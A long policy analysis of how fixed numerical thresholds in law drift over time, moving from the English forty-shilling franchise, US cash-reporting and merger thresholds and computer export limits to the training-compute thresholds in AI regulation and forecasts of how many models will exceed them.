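When Lord Grey's government drew up its English reform bill, William IV would have preferred a £10 qualification for freeholders in England too. But both parties had supporters who depended on the old figure, and ministers kept it. In a debate in 1858, Caird recalled that Lord John Russell, who introduced the bill, had described the forty-shilling freeholders as a class well suited to the vote. James Moncreiff, a former Lord Advocate, replied that the franchise had kept "the spark of liberty" alive in the days of rotten boroughs, and that Parliament had preserved it as an old institution that had done good service.

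The thresholds Parliament set for other county voters suggest that it would have chosen a figure higher than forty shillings (£2) if it had been starting afresh. The Reform Act gave the vote to copyholders and to people with leases of sixty years or more if their land was worth at least £10 a year. Tenants with shorter leases or none had to hold land worth £50 a year or pay that much in rent. So a man with a freehold cottage worth £2 a year could vote, while his neighbour with copyhold land worth £9 a year could not.

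The act did tighten the rule for people who held a freehold only for life. Their freehold now had to be worth £10 instead of forty shillings, unless they occupied the property or had acquired it by inheritance, marriage or appointment to an office. This made it harder for landowners to create voters by granting small annuities for life, which had cost so little by the 1830s. People who already held such interests when the act passed kept their votes, a protection that the Irish freeholders had not received.

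An outright freehold still needed to be worth only forty shillings. History of Parliament notes that many of the owners who voted from outside the county lived in London, and that the railways made it easier for them to take part. An inquiry in 1846 found that people claimed freehold votes on almost 600 kinds of property, including burial plots and shares in gasworks.

### Buying the vote by the plot

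Because anyone could buy an outright freehold, political campaigners began to buy them in bulk. In the 1840s Richard Cobden urged opponents of the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, to buy forty-shilling freeholds in counties where their votes would help. One of them, Charles Cowan, later an MP for Edinburgh, bought a property in Carlisle to get a vote in East Cumberland. He told the Commons in 1858 that it had been a poor investment, and that he felt somewhat ashamed when he saw his name in a list of "fagot" voters, the slang for people whose votes were manufactured this way.

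James Taylor, a Birmingham temperance campaigner, adapted the idea for people with little money. In *Freehold Land Societies*, a supporter's pamphlet of 1853, Ritchie explains how Taylor's scheme worked. Members typically paid a shilling a week towards a £30 share, which took eleven and a half years to pay off. The society bought an estate at the wholesale price, laid out roads and drains, and divided it into plots, which it usually allotted by ballot. A member who won a plot before paying off the share could take it at once with a mortgage. Legal costs, which had often equalled the price of a small plot, fell to about 25 or 30 shillings.

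Ritchie reports that there were 130 societies with 85,000 members by the end of 1852. They had bought 310 estates and made 19,500 allotments. The largest, the National, took in £190,000 in a year and later became one half of the Abbey National building society.

Ritchie credits the societies with several election results, on weak evidence. In Middlesex, a Liberal won by 195 votes. London societies had bought some 250 acres there, enough for perhaps 1,250 voters at five plots to the acre, but Ritchie does not know how many of the plots had owners by polling day or how those owners voted. In North Warwickshire, the Birmingham district swung from a majority of 196 for the sitting Tory to one of 395 against him, but he still won the seat.

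Officials sometimes tried to restore an effective minimum. One of the barristers who checked the registers struck out several society members because he thought a forty-shilling freehold ought to cost £50. The societies' plots often cost about £25 or £30. The £50 figure was reasonable if land yielded 4% a year, but the statute specified only the annual value, and Ritchie was indignant.

The Conservatives sneered at the movement and then set up a society of their own. By then the rule had defenders on every side. The cover of Ritchie's pamphlet quotes a lord chief justice, Tindal, as saying that English law recognised "nothing more sacred than the Forty-shilling Freehold Franchise". Ritchie knew that Parliament had created the franchise to keep poorer people from voting, and he enjoyed the thought that they might now use it to gain the vote.

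The forty-shilling figure survived the reforms of 1867 and 1884. After 1884, most male householders in the counties could vote because of where they lived, so a small freehold was useful mainly for a second vote elsewhere. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 abolished the freehold qualification and made residence the main test for men. Parliament had not raised the English figure in 488 years.

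### How far do the three cases compare?

In Scotland, most small owners held their land from another landowner instead of from the Crown, so under the old rules they would have had no vote even if the forty shillings had followed current values. In 1858, Moncreiff tried to estimate how many voters the English figure would add in the county of Edinburgh. He found 4,520 properties worth between £2 and £10 a year, but after removing those whose owners could already vote, he was left with only 290 that might add a voter. He opposed the change and had reason to keep the total low. Still, his count suggests that frozen valuations explain only part of the gap between Scotland's electorate and England's.

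Religion and the Clare election make the Irish case just as hard to interpret. A government that feared O'Connell's voters might have tried to disenfranchise them even if forty shillings had kept its original value. If Ireland had been quiet in the 1820s, Parliament might have left the threshold unchanged, as it did in England.

All three cases also concern votes, and people who have a vote can use it to defend the rule that gave it to them. But when a threshold imposes a duty or a tax, the people it newly covers want it raised. The English freeholders' support for the forty-shilling rule is therefore weak evidence of how companies would react to a regulatory threshold that had drifted down to them.

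None of the three countries tried raising the figure gradually. Irish voters lost their voting rights all at once after generations without a change, and nobody knows whether they would have accepted an increase of a few shillings every decade. Evidence on gradual adjustment has to come from other laws.

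## How have other fixed numbers in law been kept up to date?

### Ten thousand dollars since 1972

Since 1972, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*, a typical American household at the time earned less than that in a year.

The figure is still $10,000. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculates that a threshold with the same purchasing power as $10,000 in 1972 would have been about $72,880 in 2023.

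Banks and other businesses filed 9 million of these reports in 1992, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993). They filed 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. More than half of the 1992 reports were for $20,000 or less. Prices had already more than tripled by then, so a threshold that rose with them would have excluded most of the reports.

Inflation explains only part of the growth. Congress and the Treasury extended the duty to report to more kinds of business, and since 1987 banks have had to add up a customer's transactions over the day, which software does better than tellers. The spread of card payments probably slowed the growth. GAO isolated the effect of the threshold by looking at the amounts on the forms. A threshold adjusted for inflation would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year from 2014 to 2023. Even a $20,000 threshold would have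 removed 65% of those filed in 2023.

Investigators never look at most of them. In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3% of the reports filed over the previous ten years. They were more likely to open reports for over $50,000, but smaller reports are so numerous that more than half of those they opened were for $20,000 or less. A $20,000 threshold would therefore have spared banks a great deal of useless work, but it would also have deprived investigators of most of the reports they opened. An estimated 76% of the agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime.

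The cost is also in dispute. The Treasury's estimate works out to about $3.40 per report, while several banks and credit unions put it at between $10 and $81. At 20.9 million reports a year, the total would be between $71 million and $1.7 billion.

The Treasury chose the $10,000 figure by regulation and could have changed it the same way. It studied the question in 2004 and asked users of the reports about it in 2019, but did not change the figure either time. A law that took effect in January 2021 required the Treasury to report within a year on whether to adjust the threshold and whether to tie it to inflation. That review was almost four years late in October 2025, when a group of senators introduced the *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), which would require the Treasury to carry it out.

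The bill would also raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it every five years by the consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $1,000. Indexation would stop further drift but keep the threshold at about two-fifths of its 1972 value in real terms. A House bill to update the thresholds passed its committee in January 2026. It reached the House calendar in March, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was considering higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

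### Who gains when a rule stays the same

Political scientists study what they call policy drift, in whole government programmes as well as in single numbers. Jacob Hacker did much to establish the idea in a 2004 article on the American welfare state. He argued that the main social programmes had survived repeated attempts to cut them but protected people less and less, because jobs and families had become less secure while the programmes stayed much the same. Opponents who lacked the votes to repeal a programme could still weaken it by blocking the changes that would have kept it up to date. Blocking is far easier than repealing when a bill can be stopped at so many stages. For example, an employer who could never get the minimum wage cut can get much the same result by helping to defeat every increase while prices rise.

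On this view, leaving a rule alone is a choice if the people who could update it know what is happening, and that choice helps some people and hurts others. Leaving the $10,000 threshold alone gave investigators far more records than the Treasury originally gave them, while banks paid for it and customers gave up some privacy. *Inflation Invades Our Privacy* argues that inflation has expanded financial surveillance "silently". That may be true of the 1970s, but the Treasury almost certainly knew about the expansion after the 2004 study.

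It is harder to show that those who benefited from the inaction caused it. Most law enforcement agencies want to keep the threshold, and the Treasury consults them, but it may have missed its deadline by four years because it had other priorities. Either way, the agencies had the easier task, because the threshold would stay where it was unless banks persuaded somebody to change it. Indexation would reverse this, since the threshold would rise every few years unless opponents of the increases got the law changed.

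### Merger notices and the size of the economy

Congress has done this for mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then wait while officials decide whether it would harm competition. Amendments passed in 2000 raised the main threshold to $50 million and required the FTC to adjust it every year from 2005. The FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes the adjustment as based on the change in gross national product (GNP), the total income of the country's residents. The formula is:

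threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in fiscal year 2003)

For 2026 this gives a main threshold of $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million the year before, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026). The FTC announced the figure in January, and it applied to deals closing on or after 17 February. Officials calculate the figure but have no discretion over it. The thresholds usually rise except in recessions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026). The main threshold fell slightly in 2010 and again in 2021.

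GNP grows with population and output per person as well as with prices. If Congress had tied the threshold to consumer prices instead, it would be a little under $90 million in 2026. The GNP formula keeps the threshold at a constant share of the national economy, which makes sense if a merger matters because it is large by national standards. It makes less sense for small markets. Suppose the only two makers of a rare drug merge in a deal worth $100 million. The companies no longer have to notify the agencies in advance because the economy has grown, even though that growth does nothing to protect patients. The agencies can still challenge the merger if they learn of it another way.

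The one-off increase changed the number of filings more than indexation has. Companies reported about 4,900 transactions in fiscal year 2000 and about 1,200 in 2002, though a slump in mergers accounts for some of the fall. Since indexation began, filings have risen and fallen with the merger market, with about 1,700 in 2005, 700 in the recession year of 2009, 3,500 in the boom of 2021 and 1,800 in 2023. They have not climbed steadily as cash reports have. Nobody knows how many more filings there would have been at a fixed $50 million, because companies don't have to report deals between that figure and the indexed threshold.

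### Export limits on fast computers

GNP and consumer prices change by a few per cent in most years. Computer speeds grew far faster in the 1990s, when US export rules required companies to get a licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia. The US government feared that buyers there would use them to design weapons or break codes.

Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This is a rate, unlike the total operations used in the AI laws. The figure was "theoretical" because officials calculated it from the machine's design instead of timing it on real work.

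| Date | Limit for countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions to the limit from 1993 on, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. On average, the limit doubled about every ten months, roughly twice as fast as the number of transistors on a chip grew.

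The government said it made the increases because it could not control machines that were on sale everywhere. Officials based the 190,000 MTOPS figure on a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. Each processor therefore accounted for about 6,000 MTOPS, three times the speed of the fastest computer a Chinese military buyer could get without a licence in 1996.

In 1997, exporters sent several fast computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and one military user in China without licences, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress then required companies to notify the Commerce Department before such exports. It also used the defence authorisation act for 1998 to make the president justify every increase in the performance limit. The justification had to cover how widely foreign suppliers already sold computers between the old and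 new limits, all significant military uses for those computers, and how those uses would affect national security. A related law required GAO to assess the proposed changes.

GAO had already criticized the 1996 increase, a decision that relied heavily on a Stanford University study of foreign suppliers. In its 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, GAO reported that American manufacturers had lost no sales to foreign competitors in the countries concerned, and that those countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere. GAO also found that the government had not worked out which levels of performance mattered for which military purposes, except for nuclear weapons.

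They made similar but more detailed complaints in 2002. A trade group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had started the process in August 2001 with a letter asking for a higher limit. Industry representatives told defence officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would flood the market in early 2002, and the president's justification named ten companies as makers of them. GAO contacted all ten in the spring and found that only Unisys was producing one. Some of the others planned to do so in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to.

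The Commerce Department could have checked this with a formal study of foreign suppliers. Its officials told GAO they had not done one because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials added that the department lacked the resources. Instead, the department relied on meetings, discussions with companies and the manufacturers' websites. There was also little sign that the old limit was hurting anyone much. In 2001, the department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15.

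The government was perhaps a year or two early in treating the servers as widely available, a modest error for a limit that was doubling every ten months. GAO's stronger criticism concerns the other two parts of the justification. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could do 98% of the American military's own computing. A 2001 Energy Department study had concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would already be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The defence officials who prepared the justification said they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

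The State Department agreed that the justification had gaps but thought its conclusion was right, because a buyer could get the same power by linking many small computers into a cluster. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that clusters did not match a single large machine. GAO added that custom-built clusters were hard to operate and that some of the countries concerned had struggled to build them. Later developments favor the State Department's argument, since nearly all supercomputers are now clusters. But in 2002 it was a forecast, and the president's justification did not include it.

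Clusters also showed that MTOPS was a weak measure. Two machines can have the same theoretical speed, yet one may take far longer to finish a calculation because its processors spend most of their time waiting for data from each other. Officials in government and industry had told GAO that the measure was outdated. GAO recommended in 2000 that the agencies look for a better one, but two years later the Commerce Department was still using MTOPS and pointed out that replacing it would require changing the statute.

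The government had switched to a new unit, the weighted teraflop, by the time of GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The new measure counts high-precision floating-point operations and gives ordinary processors a third of the weight of vector processors. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and makers of specialised supercomputers then favoured them. The change therefore lowered the score of a cluster of office-grade chips relative to that of a purpose-built supercomputer. GAO found that the president's justification for the limit set in the new unit again failed to cover everything the 1998 act required.

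### Export limits on AI chips

The Commerce Department returned to performance limits in October 2022, this time for chips that could train large AI models. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16, or 4,992, on the second measure.

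Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 at arithmetic but needed no licence because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the department dropped the test of data speed and extended the limits to some slower chips that had high performance for their size, so that buyers could not get around the limits by combining several of them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which one of the new limits began. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 anyway, and that summer it agreed to grant such licences. In January 2026 it said it would consider applications case by case for chips scoring up to 21,000.

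The computer limits became outdated mainly because performance rose across the whole industry. With the AI chips, a manufacturer designed products to fall below the limit, so the department had to change what it measured as well as the threshold. The 2026 increase reflected a change in policy towards China, so indexing the limit would not have produced it.

### Formulas against decisions

The merger formula is by far the best of these arrangements for a company trying to plan, because a lawyer can estimate next year's threshold months ahead from published GNP figures. The $10,000 figure is easy to know but has become less and less useful for predicting what kind of customer a bank will have to report. The computer limit changed several times between 1999 and 2002, and exporters could only guess how much it would change next.

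How often a threshold needs adjusting depends on how fast conditions change. At 3% inflation, a cash threshold that the Treasury updates every five years would be about 14% too low just before each update, a tolerable error. If updated on the same schedule, a computer limit that needed to double every ten months would be too low by a factor of 64. Even with yearly updates, it would fall to less than half the right level by the end of each year.

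Updating a threshold by formula leaves little to lobby about from year to year, but companies and their opponents can still fight over the index and the starting figure when lawmakers write the rule. The choice between GNP and consumer prices, for example, now changes the merger threshold by more than $40 million. With the computer limits, the industry could lobby at every revision, and it had the advantage because it knew its own product plans and the Commerce Department had no independent study to set against them. The duty to justify each increase did not stop this, because GAO could criticise a poor justification but could not block it. The duty did leave a public record of what officials had failed to check.

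The drawback of a formula is that it keeps adjusting the threshold even if lawmakers chose the wrong index. If Congress had tied the computer limit to the fastest server in general sale, the limit would have risen automatically and soon passed the 10,000 MTOPS that the Energy Department thought useful to a Chinese weapons designer. But the calculations needed to design a warhead do not become harder when faster computers go on sale. A limit based on that danger should therefore have stayed fixed for as long as the government could enforce it, while a limit based on which computers the government could realistically keep from other countries had to rise with the market. The president and GAO disagreed about which purpose the limit served, and adopting an index would not have resolved that disagreement.

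## Do cheaper hardware and bigger budgets bring more models over a fixed compute line?

The export limits on fast computers went out of date because the machines kept improving. AI chips are improving too, so a dollar buys more operations each year, and developers are also spending more. Either change can lift a model over a fixed training-compute threshold, much as rising prices lifted English farms over forty shillings.

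### How fast are prices falling and budgets growing?

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, measures hardware price-performance by dividing the total speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid. After inflation, a dollar bought about two and a half times as much speed at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. Speed per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Most of the gain came after mid-2024, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips began to replace the H100.

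This measure gives an operation on 8-bit numbers half the weight of one on 16-bit numbers. The AI Act's threshold has no such adjustment. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can get about twice as many operations from the same chip, and so reaches 10^25 FLOP sooner than the 49% rate implies.

Budgets have grown much faster. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. This cost is amortised, so each run is charged only for the part of the chips' working life that it uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and the growth in the training compute of leading language models at fivefold a year.

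These rates are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for roughly three-quarters of the growth in compute and cheaper hardware for one-quarter. Part of the extra money has paid for longer runs instead of more chips. Epoch AI found that the length of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

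Growth in the cost of the most expensive training runs may have slowed already. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to track the record cost of a run, which rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or only about a doubling each year, although the database has cost estimates for only some models. Companies' total spending on compute has grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But most of a developer's compute goes to experiments and to running models for customers, and none of that counts towards the size of a single training run.

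### What does a run at each threshold cost?

An H100 working at half its peak speed performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 takes 56 million. A developer that rents all its chips pays the hourly rent per chip multiplied by the number of chip-hours.

For a developer that buys its chips, the table spreads the purchase price over the chips' life and counts the share that the run uses. It assumes that the chips last four years, work constantly at half their peak speed and use 16-bit numbers. These ownership figures are in 2025 dollars and leave out servers, electricity, buildings and staff, so they can be used to compare dates but not to compare owners with renters.

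| How the developer gets its chips | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Rents H100s, September 2024 ($3.06 an hour) | $17 million | $172 million |
| Rents H100s, June 2025 ($2.36 an hour) | $13 million | $133 million |
| Rents H100s, October 2026 ($2.74 an hour) | $15 million | $154 million |
| Buys average new chips, early 2023 | $4.5 million | $45 million |
| Buys average new chips, end of 2025 | $1.8 million | $18 million |

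The first two rents come from an index quoted in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). The third is an average of actual transactions from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which also gives a median advertised price of $3.53. At that price, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost nearly $20 million.

None of these rents dates from late 2023, when American and European officials settled on their thresholds, but two models from that year give a rough idea of what it cost to train at that scale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, puts the cost of training GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at around $100 million each. Epoch AI estimates that they took 2.1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost $20 million to $48 million, and one of 10^26 FLOP would have cost $200 million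 to $480 million.

Reaching either threshold is therefore cheaper than it was in 2023, but renters have gained little since the AI Act came into force in August 2024. Chips have been scarce, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents, which it attributed to a surge in demand for AI services. Renting newer chips doesn't save much either. In September 2026 a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, rented for $6.75 an hour and an H100 for $3.28, according to a Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The B200 is a little over twice as fast, so each operation cost only about 10% less than on an H100.

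This matters because the developers closest to the threshold are the most likely to rent chips. The biggest savings have gone to companies that buy new chips in bulk, and most of those were already far above 10^25. If the shortage ends, rental prices could fall quickly and bring several smaller developers over the threshold at once.

If hardware keeps improving by 49% a year, the hardware cost of a training run would fall to an eighth in a little over five years. The English cost of living took four centuries to rise eightfold. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. If all of it trained one model at half its peak speed, the model would pass the European threshold in under four hours and California's in a day and a half.

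### Kumar and Manning's forecast

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. Its data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, it has over 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train or has over a million monthly users. The forecast uses 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and leaves out 2024 because the list for that year was still incomplete.

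Kumar and Manning first project the total compute that the world will use for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. This rate is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast, built up from chip production and data-centre plans, and the 6.3-fold historical growth rate of training compute. They give the forecast three times as much weight as the historical rate and say that this choice is subjective.

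They then assume that 40% of the total goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, running models and other uses.

The last step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Historically, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest have fairly consistently received about 90% of the training compute, models in the next tenfold band about 9%, and so on. To turn these shares into a number of models, Kumar and Manning also need the size of the largest run, which they assume uses between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. They favour the lower part of this range because they expect more companies to compete to train the largest models.

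The assumed share of compute that goes to the largest run has a large effect on how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP. Suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP in a year to train the models they release. If the largest run takes a tenth of that, it uses 10^26 FLOP and leaves 9 × 10^26 for models between 10^25 and 10^26. A typical model in that range takes about 3 × 10^25, so there would be roughly 28 of them. If the largest run takes half instead, the compute is concentrated in fewer, bigger models, and only about nine exceed 10^25.

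Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median result, with the range containing 90% of results in brackets. The first two result columns are running totals, while the last covers only models released that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
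| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises each year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. A threshold that moves with the largest model would cover about 15 new models every year.

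Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and the actual number of models fell within the 90% range every time. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they suggest by calling it considerable, because they had used the same years to choose their assumptions. Their estimate of 23 models for 2024 is close to the 24 that Epoch had found, but they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

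The forecast is more likely to be too low than too high, since the list of notable models misses many smaller ones. By 2028, a model just above 10^25 FLOP will be small for its time, so fewer such models will meet the list's criteria. When Kumar and Manning gave smaller models a much larger share of compute to allow for this, their median forecast for 2028 rose from 165 to 359 models. Changing the weights on the two growth estimates moved the median only between 150 and 195.

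Not all of these models would fall under the AI Act. Some Chinese models are not on sale in Europe, and the Act may not treat video generators as general-purpose models. But the forecast also leaves out modified versions of models, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result for 10^26 a month later. It forecast about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts use the same list of models, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent forecasts would.

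### Have the models arrived?

The latest full count is from mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and named another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 average 34, so their forecast was on course at that point.

The list is uncertain. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Many developers no longer publish enough information to calculate a model's training compute directly, so Epoch often infers it from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the listed models have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, so an error of that size could mean their true compute is at or below the threshold, although Epoch had more direct evidence for several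 of them.

The same list has only two models with estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 later became the third, at about 5 × 10^26, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still described it as the largest known training run. Three is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025, and their median for the end of 2026 is 24 models.

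Some of the missing models probably exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI could therefore easily have trained several models of this size without announcing their compute.

But developers also changed how they used their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using much of it for experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a long run. Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than smaller competitors such as GPT-5. If bigger runs bring less benefit than developers expected, fewer models will pass 10^26 than a forecast based on total compute suggests. Kumar and Manning's figures for 10^26 therefore deserve less confidence than their figures for 10^25.

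The number of companies has grown more slowly than the number of models. Twelve companies made the 33 models, and three of them (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) made 19. The others include Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. A few, such as Mistral and Inflection, are much younger and smaller, but no university or small start-up had trained a model above 10^25.

### Is wider coverage an error?

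Heim and Koessler argue that cheaper hardware does not make a compute threshold less meaningful. Suppose a model with certain abilities takes 10^25 operations to train. If the price of chips halves, the model still takes 10^25 operations and has the same abilities, but more developers can afford to train one. A regulator could raise the threshold to reduce the burden on these developers, but it would be accepting more risk.

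The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect technological developments, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the hardware example might reflect a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more developers train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what that model can do, as better algorithms would.

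On this view, the rule is working as intended when it covers more models. The town council in the earlier example wanted to inspect places where crowds gather. If concert halls became cheaper and builders put up fifty instead of five, the council would want to inspect all fifty, because a fire in the fiftieth would be just as deadly. The forty-shilling franchise, by contrast, stopped selecting the people it was meant to select, because a man who qualified in 1830 could be far poorer than anyone who qualified in 1430.

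Cheaper hardware may even increase the total danger. It lets developers with less experience and fewer safety staff enter the field. It also makes models cheaper to run, so a criminal who steals one can run more copies for the same money. Heim and Koessler's argument concerns what a single model can do, so it leaves out these effects.

The opposite answer starts from the text of the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of "the most advanced" models. Heim and Koessler themselves read this as referring to whichever models are most advanced at the time, so that the compute threshold would need to rise with them. GPT-4 was among the most capable models when the EU settled on 10^25. A model with the same abilities today is far behind the leaders, so a rule that selects the most advanced models should no longer cover it.

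Regulators also learn less from the fiftieth model of a given ability than from the first. They covered GPT-4's generation partly because nobody knew how dangerous such models were. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have used them, and researchers have tested them at length. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as this kind of knowledge accumulates. But the argument works only if new models trained with about 10^25 FLOP are no more capable than the old ones, and better training methods make that doubtful.

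Covering more models would cost small developers more relative to their budgets, because tests and paperwork don't cost less for a smaller model. If they cost $1 million per model, they would add about 7% to the cost of a $15 million training run but only 0.2% to a $500 million one.

For now, though, a developer that can afford a $15 million training run is not very small. Epoch AI found that final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on research compute. At MiniMax, a Chinese developer, the share was about 12% excluding its video models, similar to OpenAI's. At that ratio, a developer with a $15 million run spends about $125 million on research compute. University laboratories and small start-ups would come into scope only if the cost of such a run fell to $1.5 million or less. That would take nearly six years at the current rate of hardware improvement, even if rental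 prices fell as quickly as hardware improved.

With 48 new models in 2028, the regulator would see nearly one a week. Kumar and Manning warn that such growth could strain government capacity. They suggest either adding staff and lightening the duties for less risky models, or narrowing the scope. The strain would depend on the duties. A regulator that mainly receives notices and reads safety reports could probably manage 48 models a year, especially when a few companies submit most of them. US banks, by comparison, file over 20 million cash reports.

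*Certified Safe* proposes a far more demanding system, based on how the US government certifies aircraft. Officials would authorise each large training run before it began, monitor it, and agree on a set of safety experiments that the model must pass before release. The proposal depends on there being few models to regulate, because few companies can afford to train one. If a new model arrived every week, the regulator would need many more engineers, or it would spend less time on each model, including the most advanced.

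Heim and Koessler's answer is stronger for the light duties now attached to the European and Californian thresholds. A notice and a set of tests cost little compared with a training run, and a model that proves harmless can leave the regime. If lawmakers later require a licence for every covered model, cheaper hardware will become a much better reason to raise the threshold, because harmless models will face long and expensive delays.

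## Can powerful models now stay under a fixed compute line?

Cheaper chips and bigger budgets put more models over a compute threshold, but better training methods let equally capable models stay under it. If researchers find a way to train a model with half the arithmetic and no loss of capability, one that used to take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP takes only 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. The result is under-inclusion, the opposite of what happened to the forty-shilling franchise. The closest equivalent in England would have been a long fall in prices, which would have disqualified voters who were no poorer than their fathers.

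### How do researchers measure algorithmic efficiency?

Researchers compare how much compute two training methods need to reach the same result, usually the same loss. If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^24, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of four:

compute needed with the new method = compute needed with the old method ÷ gain

In an early estimate from 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

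Ho and colleagues (2024) collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted equations relating each model's loss to its size, its training data and its year. They attributed the improvement that size and data could not explain to algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total gain in that work at 22,000-fold, which means the compute needed for a given loss halved about every nine months. The uncertainty was large, with Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time running from about five months to 14.

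Newer models also tend to be bigger, so it is hard to tell with this approach whether a 2023 model did well because of its date or its size. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the estimate by about a factor of ten.

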